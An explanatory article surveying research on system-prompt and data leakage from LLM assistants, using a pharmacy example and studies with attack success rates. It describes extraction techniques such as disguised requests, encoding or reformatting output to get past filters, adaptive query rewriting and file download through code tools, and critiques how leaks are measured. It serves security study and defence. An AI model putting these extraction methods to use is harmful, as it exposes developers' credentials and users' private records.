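# Can instructions in a prompt protect data held by an AI assistant?

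## What does it mean to protect data with a prompt?

AI assistants that answer customers on company websites run on large language models, programs that continue whatever text they receive. The company usually rents a model from a firm such as OpenAI or Google and adapts it by writing instructions in ordinary language, which its software sends to the model before the customer's messages. Developers call this text the system prompt. Users do not normally see it, so some companies keep private material in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular travel-planning assistant whose developer had put the access key for a mapping service in the system prompt so that the assistant could look up routes.

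Developers who try to protect data with a prompt often include a confidentiality instruction, a sentence telling the model not to reveal the data. When this instruction is the only barrier between a user and the data, the arrangement is called prompt-only protection. How reliable it is depends first on what the model receives.

### How the input is put together

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website. The system prompt contains the opening hours, the returns policy and a six-digit staff discount code, which the assistant has to recognise because employees order through the same chat. The assistant can also look up a customer's record, which includes her name, address and prescriptions. The person typing may be the customer, a relative collecting for her, or a stranger who knows her phone number. So the company tells the assistant in the system prompt not to reveal the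 code or the contents of any record.

In the simplest kind of application, the program joins its own instructions to the user's text and calls the model on the result, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *Prompt injection*. Assistants that use tools do this repeatedly, in a loop that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. Suppose someone asks whether an order is ready. The software takes the system prompt and the user's message, and may add relevant-looking passages from a store of documents, in this case medicine leaflets. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to pass to it, here an order lookup and a phone number. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result, which includes the customer's record, to the text. The model runs again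 on the longer text, and the loop continues until the model produces a reply.

Many assistants also have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's input. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. The AI company Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the things developers of such systems have to manage.

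A model's context window is all the text it can read when it produces a reply. The model processes this text as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments, often a word or part of a word, represented as numbers. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens. Wang and colleagues contrast this with conventional programs, which have separate channels for different kinds of input. They class the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, retrieved documents as partly trusted and tool results as untrusted, though all of these are in the same sequence. That classification suits an assistant that works on its user's behalf, but it fits the pharmacy badly because the user may be the person the company wants to keep the code from.

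The model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step it computes

P(next token | system prompt, messages, documents, tool results, reply so far).

The discount code and the record are in-context secrets, which are protected values or passages present in the context window. The confidentiality instruction is in the context window too, and the model's output is conditioned on all three. If the instruction works, it makes the model unlikely to produce the tokens that spell out the code, but the code remains in the context.

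### An instruction compared with a permission

Suppose the chain kept the same code in a database instead. A cashier's terminal sends a query under the cashier's account, and the database software checks that account against a list of permissions before it returns anything. An account without permission gets an error, however the request is worded. The error is the same whatever the six digits are, so it reveals nothing about them.

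Permissions also fail when administrators grant the wrong ones or programmers make mistakes. But each failure comes from a particular setting or line of code that someone can find and correct, and the correction then applies to every later request.

With prompt-only protection, the application first gives the code to the model, which then decides, while writing its reply, whether the user may have it. A user who rewords a request changes the input to that decision.

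The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret, use it as a security control or put credentials in it. The entry's Japanese translation, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, places the underlying fault more in delegating authorisation checks to the model than in the disclosure itself. OWASP's 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, includes "hidden context exposure" and no longer has an entry for system prompts alone. The newer name fits the pharmacy better, because its customer record reaches the model through a tool and never appears in the system prompt.

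The advice about credentials is easy to follow for a mapping key but harder for the record, because the assistant needs at least some of the record to say whether the order is ready.

### Four ways for the data to get out

The most familiar attack is extraction, in which a user tries to make the assistant disclose protected material. At the pharmacy, he might ask for the code outright, claim to manage a branch, or set an innocent-looking task whose result would contain it. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with no more access than any customer. He can send as many messages as he likes through the public chat window, but knows nothing about the system prompt or the model's internals.

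In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants hostile text in something the assistant reads. Say the pharmacy's assistant opens a manufacturer's web page to check a dosage, and the page contains instructions to send the customer's record to an outside address. The user has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* describes an early demonstration by others, in which a page open in the user's browser got Microsoft's search assistant to try to collect that user's personal information.

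To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to send it out. In chat products, one way was an image link in the reply, because the browser contacts the link's address to fetch the image, and the address can contain text. Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in June 2023. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reported that the product then loaded images only from a few trusted domains, which its author thought was at least part of the fix. The browser enforces that rule regardless of what the model writes, so the rule is more like a database permission than an instruction.

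However, of the 37 papers on injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, only four studied attacks on confidentiality, while 30 studied attacks meant to make a system do or say something its developer had not intended. A high success rate in this literature therefore usually means that an attacker redirected the assistant, not necessarily that private data left the system.

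An assistant can also leak data when no one is attacking it. If the customer's daughter asks when the shop closes on Saturday, the assistant might give the time and add that her mother's antidepressants are waiting at the counter. This is context echoing, in which an assistant repeats material from its context window that the task did not call for. A defence that screens messages for hostile requests would not block this exchange, because the daughter's question was ordinary.

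The remaining case is inference, where a reader works out a secret that the assistant never states. Suppose a user guesses at the discount code. The assistant says that each wrong guess is not valid, but when the user guesses correctly, it declines to discuss staff codes. The user now has the code, even though every reply complied with the instruction. The Japanese translation of OWASP's entry describes how an attacker can similarly work out many of a system prompt's restrictions by sending messages and watching the results, without seeing the wording.

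### The first cases

The security firm Preamble says it discovered the flaw in the spring of 2022. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes a private report to OpenAI on 3 May of that year. Public discussion grew rapidly in September, when Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wrote up examples by Riley Goodside in which text submitted for translation overrode the request to translate it. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic paper, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, in November. They ran 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications on GPT-3 and distinguished goal hijacking, which makes the model print a string the attacker chose, from prompt leaking, which makes it print its instructions. In their main results, hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6 per cent of attempts and leaking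 in up to 23.6 per cent.

Microsoft presented its new Bing Chat on a Tuesday in February 2023. By Wednesday a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, had obtained its initial instructions, as Ars Technica reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions gave the assistant the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose the name. Another line, quoted by Willison (2023), told it to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent", so the text Liu extracted included the instruction to keep it confidential. By Friday his original request had stopped working, but he soon found another that worked.

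### What counts as a disclosure

Figures such as 23.6 per cent are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that produce a disclosure, as that test defines disclosure. The division is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in the definition. Suppose that five attempts on the pharmacy's assistant end in five different replies:

| Reply | Exact match with the stored text | A protected fact, in any form | Any part of a protected fact |
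|---|---|---|---|
| The six-digit code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same code in an encoded form | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first four digits of the code | No | No | Yes |
| A remark that the customer takes an antidepressant | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented six-digit code | No | No | No |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Exact matching takes little compute and requires no judgement, so it seems the natural choice for a short code, but it can miss text that the model has transformed. Perez and Ribeiro suggested monitoring an application's output for the text of its prompt. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) objects that users can have the model encode its answer in a form that they can decode but the filter misses. A scorer that searches for the original string will miss the same encoded answers and make a defence look stronger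 than it is.

Exact matching is nearly useless for detecting leaks of the customer's record. The harm comes from revealing that she takes an antidepressant, and a reply can do that without repeating any phrase from the record. A human reviewer or a second model has to judge what the reply means, and such judges make mistakes and disagree.

How useful a partial disclosure is to an attacker depends on the secret. Revealing four digits of a six-digit code cuts the possible codes from a million to a hundred, few enough to try by hand. The first line of a long system prompt may reveal nothing of interest. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) defines prompt leaking as printing part or all of the original prompt, so both cases count the same as a complete copy. A study that counts only complete copies will report a lower leak rate from the same transcripts.

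Someone testing a deployed product can't easily recognize an invented code like the one in the last row, because only the developer knows what the prompt contains and language models readily make up plausible text. Laboratory testers can check the answer because they planted the secret themselves. When the Bing instructions appeared, The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have hallucinated them. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the same list by a different method, and the following Tuesday Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine, according to Ars Technica.

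Yang and colleagues, who found that most of the deployed applications they tested leaked, used a similar check. They asked developers for confirmation when they could reach them. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and required at least seven replies with consistent content, and two researchers then reviewed the logs separately. This is a sensible guard against invented content, although a model can also invent the same thing repeatedly. But it is a poor test of whether a discount code is safe, because a code that appeared in three of the ten replies would not meet the threshold, even though an attacker needs to see it only once.

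Success rates also depend on what is counted. Yang and colleagues give one verdict per application, while other tests count single attempts, and the two kinds of figure can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5 per cent success rate per attempt gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since similar requests tend to fail together, which lowers the chance, and an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it.

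The leak rate also depends as much on the attack as on the model. Perez and Ribeiro asked GPT-3 for its instructions in three different phrasings, which succeeded in 2.9, 12.1 and 23.6 per cent of attempts. Testing only the first would have made GPT-3 seem fairly unlikely to reveal its instructions. (The 2023 survey gives 28.6 per cent for the same experiment, which does not match Perez and Ribeiro's table.)

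## How often do deployed assistants reveal what they were told to protect?

In a study that appeared in June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms where people build assistants and offer them to the public: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The team chose applications that covered a range of popularity, functions and categories, and sent them extraction queries already circulating in open-source security communities. System prompts leaked from 1,064 applications, or 88.7 per cent. Rates by platform ranged from 81.0 to 93.5 per cent, but the published results don't show which platform had which rate.

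An application counted as leaking only if a developer confirmed the leak or the application gave seven consistent replies in ten. If it passed the consistency test, a user who knew the right query would usually succeed on the first try. Applications that leaked less reliably are counted among the 136 that did not leak.

The sample is an imperfect guide to assistants like the pharmacy's, because anyone can publish in these stores, while a company that builds its own product might screen messages or replies as well as write instructions. The platforms also run on different models, so the rates describe the products as they were when tested and can't be attributed to any one model.

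Most of what leaked was not very sensitive. Every leaked prompt revealed the application's task and rules, which would help a competitor copy the application. Details of the workflow, such as the names and inputs of tools, appeared in 5.1 per cent of cases, and private documents from the application's knowledge base in 4.7 per cent. A developer's personal details, in some cases a home address, appeared in 2.9 per cent. Access secrets, such as keys for outside services, appeared in 1.6 per cent, or about 17 applications, and internal rules for resisting attacks in 0.8 per cent. Some prompts may fall into more than one of these categories, so at least about 85 per cent of the leaks exposed only the application's task and rules.

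However, the 1.6 per cent is low mainly because few developers put keys in prompts, so it does not measure the risk to a key that is in one. An attacker who obtains a whole prompt obtains any key in it. The risk to the pharmacy's discount code is therefore probably closer to the overall leak rate, although a model might withhold the code while repeating the rest.

### Checking extractions against known prompts

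Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers, but they don't say how many of the 1,064 leaks a developer confirmed and how many are supported only by consistent output. The researchers in an older study knew the actual prompts, so their results give some idea of how reliable consistent output is as evidence of a leak.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, gave 11 models prompts from three public collections and tried to recover each prompt with up to 105 queries. They counted a prompt as extracted if their best guess contained at least 90 per cent of its tokens in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, the success rate ranged from 67.9 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 95.2 per cent for Llama-2-chat-70B, with GPT-4 at 86.0 per cent. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. The tests included no confidentiality instruction,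 so they show how readily the models of 2023 repeated a prompt they had not been told to protect.

The researchers also trained a small model to judge whether an extraction was genuine by comparing it with the replies to other queries. More than 90 per cent of the extractions it rated highly were correct, except with Alpaca-7B, where 80 per cent were. This only partly supports the 2026 study's method, because agreement between replies to different queries is better evidence than agreement between replies to one repeated query.

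The 2023 study also reported that Bing Chat, which had been instructed to keep its prompt confidential, revealed it when asked in Japanese. The same request in English failed, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that Microsoft was filtering out English copies of the prompt.

They built a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped the original attack completely on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise their output in a way that the attacker could reverse. With the filter still running, this recovered an average of 72.3 per cent of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, the most capable of the three models in this test, and 35.2 per cent from Vicuna-33B. It recovered almost none from Alpaca-7B, the smallest, which was poor at following the instructions for the disguise.

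### What the 52 per cent figure means

About 52 per cent of the leaking applications in the 2026 measurement had a confidentiality instruction. This figure doesn't measure what share of the applications with an instruction leaked, which is what a developer wants to know. Nobody outside the platforms can calculate that share exactly, because the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak remain hidden, but it is possible to put a lower limit on it.

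Since 52 per cent of 1,064 is 553, there were 553 leaking applications with an instruction and 511 without. Let x be the number of non-leaking applications that had an instruction, which must lie between 0 and 136. Then:

Leak rate with an instruction = 553 / (553 + x)

Leak rate without an instruction = 511 / (511 + 136 − x)

| Non-leaking applications with an instruction (x) | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without |
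|---|---|---|
| All 136 | 553 of 689 (80.3%) | 511 of 511 (100%) |
| 71, the same share as among leaking applications | 553 of 624 (88.6%) | 511 of 576 (88.7%) |
| None | 553 of 553 (100%) | 511 of 647 (79.0%) |

So even on the assumption most favourable to the instruction, about 80 per cent of the applications that had one leaked anyway.

These figures can't show whether the instruction helped at all. In the first row, applications with an instruction leaked 20 percentage points less often than those without. In the second, both groups leaked equally often, and in the last, applications with an instruction leaked more often. The last row seems unlikely, but the counts don't rule it out. Developers who write such instructions may also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as having more to hide or taking more care generally.

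Rounding hardly affects the lower limit, since anything from 51.5 to 52.5 per cent gives a result between 80.1 and 80.4. A more serious problem is that the researchers could see an instruction only if it came out with the rest of the prompt. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, noticed that some assistants disclosed everything except their defensive text. If that happened here too, more than 52 per cent of the leaking applications had an instruction, and the true lower limit is higher.

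The leak rate could also be overstated if some of the 1,064 leaks were invented prompts. Suppose one in ten was, a higher error rate than Zhang and colleagues found for most models. That leaves 958 real leaks, 498 of them from applications with an instruction, and 242 applications that kept their prompts. The lower limit then falls to 498 of 740, or 67 per cent, which would still be a poor result for a developer who relied on the instruction alone.

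### Measurements on OpenAI's store

Wei and Xue's own results are similar. They tested 10,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files and can publish in OpenAI's store. The researchers first asked plainly for the instructions. If that failed, they disguised the request as another task, and as a last resort they tried to reconstruct the instructions from a longer conversation.

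Researchers identified 2,157 GPTs with an explicit defensive statement. Plain requests extracted the instructions of 77.5 per cent of these. Disguised requests, some of which the researchers had to refine by hand, brought the total to about 95 per cent. Only 53 GPTs, or 2.5 per cent, revealed nothing usable.

The 77.5 per cent figure assumes that all 485 GPTs on which plain requests failed had a defensive statement, giving a total of 2,157 GPTs with statements (1,672 + 485). But Wei and Xue never obtained the original instructions of 107 of the 485. The first row of the table above makes the same assumption, so 77.5 per cent is also a lower limit. If the assumption holds, all 7,843 GPTs without a statement revealed their instructions in response to plain requests, and the statements stopped such requests in a little over a fifth of the GPTs that had them. The statements therefore gave some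 protection against casual curiosity but little against users prepared to try a second approach.

The researchers' first test for a leak was weak because it accepted any reply containing the sentence with which OpenAI opens every GPT's instructions, and a model could produce that sentence without revealing anything else. So they repeated the extraction on 500 of the GPTs that had leaked, using three different queries. The results were nearly identical for 80.5 per cent of them. Most of the others differed because some replies also included OpenAI's own standard instructions. The researchers also used extracted instructions to build copies of 50 GPTs, choosing those whose instructions had been hardest to extract. Each copy's replies resembled the original's almost as closely as two replies from the original resembled each other.

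Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested 14,904 GPTs from a random sample and also found leakage in more than 90 per cent. The figure is 92.20 per cent in their abstract and 92.90 per cent in their list of contributions. They used a fixed set of queries, so the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill at improvising.

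The studies differ more on how common confidentiality instructions are. Wei and Xue found them in about a fifth of GPTs, while the six-platform study found them in about half of the applications that leaked. Developers may have become more cautious between the two studies, or other platforms may attract developers who write such instructions more often.

### Uploaded files

The most valuable data is often outside the system prompt, like the pharmacy's customer records. Builders of custom GPTs, for example, can upload files for the assistant to consult. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the public listings of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024, and found that 154,870 had such files.

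The researchers then examined how the platform handled the files of 1,466 GPTs. At the start of each conversation, OpenAI's server sent the files' titles and sizes to the user's browser. When a GPT searched its files, the server also sent the full text of any files it retrieved, which exposed 55.3 per cent of the files in the GPTs tested. None of this appeared in the chat window, but a user who monitored the browser's network traffic could read it. The exposure didn't depend on what the model wrote in its reply, so a model that refused every request for the files would not have prevented it.

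Another flaw let users download the original files. Some GPTs have a tool for running code, and the platform placed uploaded files where that code could read them. The platform blocked users from downloading the originals, but not new files that the tool made from them. Shen and colleagues obtained original files from 284 of 296 GPTs that had the tool and from none of the 154 that didn't.

Of the 12 GPTs that had the tool but leaked nothing, six had a technical fault. In the other six, the builder had told the model not to reveal the files, and the model refused. The instruction sometimes worked, but its success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 284 GPTs that leaked had similar instructions. Even in the six that refused, the files' contents were still accessible through the search tool.

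The team reviewed 566 of the downloaded PDFs and judged that 163 infringed copyright. The downloads also included a listed company's internal forms and training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000.

Asking a GPT for its files gave less reliable results. Shen and colleagues had already read the real file titles in the network traffic, so they could check the titles a GPT gave in its reply. The titles were accurate 84.2 per cent of the time when the GPT had the code tool and 65.4 per cent when it didn't. Some replies listed only a few of the files, and others listed files that did not exist. This is a reason to be wary of earlier studies that counted a leak whenever a GPT named a file. One of them reported success on 41.2 per cent of 1,000 GPTs but could not check the names.

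### Retrieved documents

Companies with larger collections usually keep them in a searchable store, like the pharmacy's store of medicine leaflets. To extract everything in such a store, an attacker has to write queries that make the search return passages he hasn't seen, and then get the model to copy them out.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built systems of this kind around four models. In the tests below, the store held 1,000 entries from a collection of online medical consultations, each query retrieved ten of them, and the attacker could send about 300 queries. The researchers ran every attack with and without a simple confidentiality instruction in the system prompt. Five of the six attacks were taken or adapted from earlier work. The sixth was their own adaptive attack, which they revised in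 response to the defence. One model proposed new wordings for the request and another scored the results, for up to 20 rounds.

The table shows the share of the 1,000 entries that each attack extracted. An entry counted as extracted only if the reply reproduced it almost word for word, so a summary of a patient's illness would not have counted.

| Model | Best of the five other attacks, no instruction | Same, with instruction | Adaptive attack, no instruction | Same, with instruction |
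|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.3% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

This is better evidence about the instruction's effect than the surveys of deployed applications, because the researchers tested the same systems with and without it. The instruction was valuable against the five other attacks, and stopped them altogether on two of the models, but it made almost no difference against the adaptive attack. A developer who had tested GPT-4o mini only with published attacks would have concluded that the instruction solved the problem, even though a more persistent attacker could still take nearly half the store.

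More recent models also copied out retrieved text when Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested them in *LeakDojo*. They ran six published attacks of 200 queries each and scored each attack by how much it extracted, as a percentage of what it would have extracted if every query had produced only new passages. On a store of company emails, the best attack scored 88.3 per cent against Gemini-3-flash and 83.2 per cent against GPT-5.1. The same attack scored only 6.8 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, but a different one scored 64.4 per cent. A low score for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

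They also found that the total leakage is roughly a product of two rates:

leakage ≈ share of queries that make the model copy text × share of the maximum that the search retrieves

In one test on scientific abstracts, Gemini-3-flash copied text in response to 99.0 per cent of queries, but repeated matches held the second rate down to 37.7 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 37.3 per cent, which matches the measured result. A confidentiality instruction can reduce only the first rate, because the second depends on the search software and on how many queries the attacker can send.

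These figures come from systems without a dedicated defence, so they don't show whether an instruction would have helped. *LeakDojo* and the study by He and colleagues both used systems built for the research, which made it possible to check exactly what leaked. Neither study shows how often a company's live document store leaks its contents.

### How vendors classify the leaks

All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu classified the prompt leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and recognised them under their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. The other four assigned no severity. In its bounty policy, which the study cites from 2025, OpenAI explains that model safety problems do not fit such programmes well because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

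That is a reasonable description of a prompt leak, since no single line of code is at fault, but it doesn't fit the file downloads. Shen and colleagues classify those as broken access control, an ordinary software flaw that a platform can repair by applying the same permissions to copies as to originals. They reported it to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. A developer whose data leaks may therefore get a fix if the platform's software was at fault, but has less reason to expect one if the model didn't follow an instruction.

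Many of the developers who replied to Yang and colleagues were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some removed personal information or revoked exposed credentials, and the developer of the travel-planning assistant cancelled the mapping key.

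## Does better wording make the instruction hold?

A confidentiality instruction can be a single sentence or a page of rules, so a developer whose assistant leaked might reasonably blame the wording. To test whether the wording matters, researchers have to choose the system prompt themselves, change only the instruction, and attack each version in the same way, which isn't possible in a survey of live products.

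### A plain sentence and a list of known attacks

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind from January 2026. The attacking program, JustAsk, uses a language model to choose among 28 types of extraction request, favouring those that have worked before. The researchers ran it on four models with three versions of each system prompt. The first version had no confidentiality instruction. The second added a polite sentence asking the model not to share its configuration details with users. The third added about 2,500 characters, which listed the types of request that JustAsk uses and gave the model a sentence for refusing them.

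The researchers used an embedding model to score how close each extracted text was in meaning to the true prompt. Such a model turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Identical texts score 1. The average score was 0.719 with no instruction. The plain sentence lowered it by 6.0 per cent, to 0.676, and the list of attacks lowered it by 18.4 per cent, to 0.587. On the Claude model, the plain sentence made the result slightly worse.

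These percentages probably understate the effect, because the score doesn't fall to zero when nothing leaks. The researchers had built the test prompts from the models' own earlier descriptions of their guidelines, so a model that ignored its system prompt and described itself in general terms would still produce text similar to the prompt. If such a reply scored 0.5, only 0.219 of the original 0.719 would reflect disclosure, and the plain sentence would have removed about 20 per cent of that and the list about 60 per cent. The 0.5 is invented, but any score above zero for such a reply would mean that the published percentages are too low.

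The experiment also provides little evidence about short secrets such as the pharmacy's discount code. Zheng and colleagues planted keys and tokens in the prompts in earlier versions, but dropped them partly because they "proved impractical to extract". This is mildly encouraging for the pharmacy, although the researchers give no figures.

### The claim of success on 41 models

JustAsk is better known for the larger claim that it recovered the system prompts of all 41 commercial models in a separate test. Zheng and colleagues did not know the true prompt in most of these cases, so they judged success by consistency. They compared repeated answers to the same type of request, as well as answers to different types, and counted a success if the average similarity was at least 0.7.

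It is doubtful that most of these models had a system prompt to recover. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Someone who calls a model directly, rather than through a finished product, can leave out the system prompt, and the company hosting the model might not add one. Without one, a model asked for its instructions can only make them up or describe the behaviour it learned in training.

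Such a description could easily pass the consistency test. Companies train their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model is likely to describe itself in those terms however it is asked. For 68 per cent of the models, the extracted text amounted to a basic identity and general guidelines of this sort. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which would be odd if they were reading from a prompt their developer wrote. Step3, made by StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its maker depending on the type of request, and still passed with a score of 0.77. The successful conversation with GPT-5.2-codex ended with requests for a template that the model could present as fictional.

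The 100 per cent figure also depends on the threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, 73.2 per cent of the models would have counted as successes, and with 0.85, 46.3 per cent would have.

The researchers checked a few extractions against real prompts. The company xAI had published the prompt for its Grok model, and JustAsk's version had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt that outsiders had recovered from the software. In the controlled experiment, consistency between answers also correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94). But all these checks used models that had a prompt, so they don't measure how often a model without one passes the consistency test. The results on the 41 models are good evidence that models describe themselves consistently, but much weaker evidence that 41 hidden prompts leaked. The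 consistency rule that Yang and colleagues used on deployed applications has a similar weakness, but developers had built those applications by writing instructions, so they did have prompts to extract.

### Larger reductions in other experiments

Zheng and colleagues describe the 18.4 per cent reduction as the most protection that wording can provide in practice, at least for developers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface. Two experiments from 2025 produced far larger reductions.

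Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested five models on three collections of system prompts. They asked for the system prompt in three ways: with step-by-step directions, with examples of the desired reply, and with the request placed between two innocent questions. They compared unprotected prompts with prompts that had an added safety instruction and prompts that had safety instructions before and after the original text. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for each model across the collections and requests.

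| Model | No instruction | Added instruction | Instructions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.5–99.2% | 0% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7–80% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 67.3–99.0% | 0–16.5% | 0–5% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 53.5–95.2% | 1.4–78.7% | 0–6% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 68.0–89.4% | 64.6–74.5% | 19.2–68% |

A simple instruction stopped every attack on the two OpenAI models. On Falcon-3, adding a second set of instructions cut the highest attack success rate from 78.7 to 6 per cent. On Gemma-2, the simple instruction helped little, and some attack success rates stayed above 60 per cent even with the second set. The paper's references point to a version of Gemma specialised for drug development, so the standard model might do better. A developer can't assume that wording tested on one model will work as well on another.

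The published rates for the three requests differ by as much as 41 percentage points without the added instruction, but with it they are identical in every collection and on every model. Das and colleagues most likely measured the instruction's effect once for each collection and entered the result three times. If so, there is less evidence for this defence than there appears to be.

They also counted an extraction only if it was nearly the same as the original prompt, with a similarity of at least 0.9. A loose summary could fall short of that, and a reply containing only a secret code would too.

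*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) used both a strict and a looser definition of a successful extraction, and the results were very different. When GPT-5-mini had no confidentiality instruction and received polite extraction requests, none of its replies reproduced 90 per cent or more of a prompt in the original order. But a second language model judged that the replies paraphrased the prompt in 54 per cent of cases.

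Their main contribution is a method that searches for protective wording automatically. A language model proposes five pieces of text to add to the end of a given system prompt. The software tries each one against 50 extraction requests, and also checks that the assistant still answers ordinary questions properly. It then shows the language model the best texts so far with their scores and asks for five better ones, for up to ten rounds. A text that makes the ordinary answers too much worse receives a heavy penalty. The leakage score is

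L = (1/10) × ln Σ exp(10 × r_a)

where r_a is the share of the system prompt that the reply to request a reproduces in the right order, and the sum runs over all 50 requests. The exponential gives by far the most weight to the most successful requests, so L is an approximation to the worst case. It is a loose one, however. The search can stop once L is below 0.65, and a single request that recovered 64 per cent of the prompt would still meet this condition if the other 49 recovered nothing.

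The next table shows the results for 59 requests of various types, as judged by the second model. The system prompts were 30 examples written for applications such as customer support and education. The plain instruction was one sentence telling the model not to reveal or describe its prompt.

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
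| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

The optimised text also kept the rate at or below 13 per cent in all the other tests. This result is the best evidence that wording can make a large difference, and it is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 18.4 per cent. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because a count of successful extractions can fall to zero, unlike the similarity score.

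The search never used the 59 requests, so the new wording was not simply tuned to pass the test. But nobody revised the requests after seeing how the wording worked, and some were of the same general types as the 50 used in the search. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that protection might not carry over to unfamiliar types of attack.

Their rates are also averages over requests. A rate of 8 per cent could mean that each of the 59 requests worked on 8 per cent of prompts, or that five requests always worked and the rest never did. The second would be much worse for a developer, because attackers share the requests that work.

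A more recent paper, *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), also reports that an instruction to ignore requests for the system prompt weakened every attack tested. The researchers expected this because they had not designed any of the attacks to get past a defence. In the document-store tests, when He and colleagues revised an attack in response to the instruction, the instruction lost nearly all its effect. The favourable results are therefore valid, but only for attackers who use a fixed list of requests.

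### Requests for a different format

The obvious way to test an instruction is to ask the assistant for the secret. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured how much this test misses. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive material, for assistants in areas such as finance and healthcare, and asked seven models directly for that material. They report that 46 of the prompts passed on every model. The other 34 failed on at least one, so the direct test is worth running.

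The researchers then asked the models to print the 46 prompts in formats that software uses for configuration files or logs, and in simple ciphers or symbol systems such as Morse code. Each attempt was one short message from a fixed template. A second language model decided whether the reply disclosed anything protected, even a fragment or a paraphrase.

Configuration formats were generally the most effective and symbol systems the least. On GPT-4.1-mini, three formats succeeded with more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best succeeded with 44 of 46. The paper describes rates above 90 per cent as common, but no single format reached that level on any of the other six models.

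By design, all 46 prompts withstood every direct request. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that GPT-4.1-mini kept its instructions confidential, but a single message of a different kind could extract at least part of almost any of the prompts. Adding a few reformatting requests to the test would help. But Sahu and colleagues also noticed that one extra word could substantially change a request's success rate, so a refusal is evidence only about that request and very similar ones.

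The team next tried to improve the instructions by having a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, rewrite each prompt's loose confidentiality statement as explicit rules. In their published example, the new rules take priority over every other request and forbid the assistant to reveal any part of a key or anything that would help someone reconstruct it, but they don't mention particular formats. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of 13 formats on each model, before and after the rewording. The most effective format was not always the same.

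| Model | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% | 63.0% |
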